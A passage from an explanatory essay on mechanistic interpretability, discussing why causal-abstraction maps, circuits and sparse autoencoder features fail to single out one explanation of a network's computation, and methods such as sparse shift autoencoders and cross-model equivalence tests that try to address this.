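Copying the first coordinate from "The woman" into "The man" gives (1, 0). Mapping this back gives h<sub>1</sub> = 1 and h<sub>2</sub> = 1, so the model now writes "are". The connection between gender and the verb comes from the map, even though the swap seems to show that gender controls the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a map that did this in Pythia-1B.

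The patches that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's MLP worked similarly, by combining a direction that has no effect with a dormant one. The newer result is more general, because the model may use both directions all the time for other purposes.

The same problem affects a more plausible variable, the carried one in addition. In the *MIB* benchmark, rotations had failed to find it in Llama-3.1 8B. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues also allowed any reversible linear change to just two of the rotated coordinates, the swaps worked. However, deleting those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting random pairs left it at 99.1%. They acknowledge that other components could have compensated for the deletion. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that they could also train maps that used the carried one to change the answer by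 amounts other than ten, which carrying never does.

### Replies to the triviality argument

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued against simple accounts of computation, on which a physical system runs a program if its states map onto the program's states. They objected that with no limits on the map, far too many objects run far too many programs, which makes computation trivial. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of this argument because the theorem also allows for interventions.

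They largely accept its conclusion. In their view, a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some map makes the two respond alike, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But such a claim can be true without explaining anything. People usually want to know what a system will do on untried inputs or after further training, and a map designed around known inputs doesn't help predict that.

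They illustrate this with a child who can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces match in the same way. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the child should also succeed with up and down arrows. Failure would show that the explanation was too general. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that locating an algorithm's variables with linear maps helped predict how models would perform on new versions of a task.

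This reply is a large concession. On the minimal account, the lookup network does add the first two numbers first, but most people who say that of a network mean something that is false of the lookup network. Geiger, Harding and Icard also take some comfort from how hard the maps were to learn. But they were hard to learn for only one of the three algorithms in the matching task, for which even non-linear maps stayed at about 50%. Sutter and colleagues learned nearly perfect maps for the other two.

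Testing on new inputs rules out some bad maps. A non-linear map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names failed on another. But this test may not rule out a linear map that joins two unrelated directions. A direction that separates men from women may well work for nouns that weren't in the training set, and the maps in *Parasite Features* worked on held-out examples.

Another option is to limit how complex the map can be. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, and Hewitt and Liang's use of random labels was one response. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, which is the dilemma in their title, but they found that simpler maps were enough later in training. A comparison with a random network of the same design is therefore useful, because it shows how much of the score the map can achieve without help from the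 model's training.

Could we simply prefer the simplest explanation? Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single one out in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give simplicity a place in a longer list of virtues. One is that an explanation should be "hard to vary", meaning that no small edit improves the value of

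log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. This penalises explanations that someone has patched up to fit awkward results. But the rule compares an explanation only with its near neighbours, so two very different explanations can both satisfy it.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a method for testing whether two models work the same way without choosing an explanation for either. The method makes variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. It then checks whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score is 0 if they always do and 1 if the two models cannot be told apart.

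They tried this on transformers built by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list, and the other two counted. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between the sorting and counting ones. On the task of choosing the right name, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This is encouraging because it agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. But the method needs a circuit to start from, and Méloux and colleagues found that circuits are not unique either.

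### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network well enough. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions from different starting points.

This is reasonable when the explanations agree about everything the user cares about. Someone who wants to predict a network's XOR answers can use any of the 45,543. But the choice can matter to someone who wants to change the network. Deleting one circuit may not stop a behaviour that another circuit can also produce, and explanations that place a variable in different neurons lead to different choices of which neurons to edit. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact match between two models'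 responses does not determine where each variable is.

So an explanation can only be called "good enough" for a stated set of inputs and interventions. Researchers can choose among the explanations that pass the tests by convenience when working within that set, but those explanations may make different predictions outside it. A researcher who has kept only one of them won't see that they disagree.

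### Why training does not fix a sparse autoencoder's features

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, even though training chooses the features and nobody has to propose an algorithm. More than one dictionary can reconstruct the activations accurately from a few features.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the text mentions a city, and the second is 1 if that city is Paris. The table compares two dictionaries that reconstruct every activation exactly.

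| Text mentions | Activation | Features active in dictionary 1 | Features active in dictionary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No city | (0, 0) | None | None |
| Berlin | (1, 0) | "City" | "City other than Paris" |
| Paris | (1, 1) | "City" and "Paris" | "Paris" |

Dictionary 2 never needs more than one feature, so training for sparsity favours it. But if the next layer reads only the first number, the network uses the concept "city", for which dictionary 2 has no single feature. The loss function contains no term for what later layers do with the activation, so a lower loss is not evidence that the autoencoder has found the concepts the network uses.

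Without the reward for sparsity, there would be even more solutions to choose from, because any reversible mixture of the two numbers reconstructs the activation equally well. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs, going back to 1999, that no method can recover hidden variables from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Chance in training also affects which features an autoencoder learns, as Paulo and Belrose report in their 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

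Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether there is one correct dictionary in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). In their "stitching" experiments, they moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features already in the smaller autoencoder. Others improved its reconstructions when added, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. But many features split into parts when they trained another autoencoder on the feature directions, so a larger dictionary is not simply a more complete list. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features that included "scientist" and "Germany".

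Readable features don't prove that a model learned a computation, either. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Llama-3.1-70B described 100 features per autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature.

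The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a word, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

Random networks may score well because they still receive the same vector each time a word appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and "activates on the word *cat*" describes it accurately. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they stayed tied to one word or a few. The description scores do not measure this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, but they do not conclude that autoencoders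 find nothing in trained models.

### Recovering concepts from paired texts

Researchers in causal representation learning study which extra assumptions would leave only one explanation. One example is the *sparse shift autoencoder*, a method that Shruti Joshi and others published in 2025. It learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts, without labels for which ones. Its key assumption is that the pairs vary enough that the same concepts do not always change together.

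Suppose sentiment moves an activation along the direction (1, 1) and topic moves it along (1, −1). Two reviews of the same hotel, one happy and one angry, then differ by a multiple of (1, 1), while two equally cheerful texts, one about holidays and one about gardening, differ by a multiple of (1, −1). With enough pairs of both kinds, the dictionary that represents each difference with the fewest features contains exactly these two directions.

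Under its assumptions, the method recovers the concepts that varied, up to their order and scale. The sentiment feature might come first or second, and its values might be twice as large in one analysis as in another, but it will not mix sentiment with topic. A person still has to work out which concept each feature represents.

The guarantee fails for these two concepts if they always change together, as in the earlier example of cheerful holiday texts and gloomy tax texts. All the differences then lie along one blended direction, such as (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), and more pairs of the same kind would not separate the two concepts.

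This improves on an ordinary sparse autoencoder because the assumption is about the data, so a researcher can try to satisfy it by choosing the pairs. But even a perfect result does not show that the model uses the concept, because the guarantee covers only how activations relate to the texts that produced them, not how the rest of the network uses them. For example, the earlier network copies whether a review ends with an exclamation mark into an activation but does not use it. Pairs of reviews that differ only in their punctuation would identify that activation correctly, even though it has no effect on the output.

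A researcher still has to change the recovered feature and measure the effect. If the output changed as predicted, the result would be more convincing than the same result for a direction from distributed alignment search. Sparse shift autoencoders find their directions without using the outputs, so the change is much less likely to be a product of the search.
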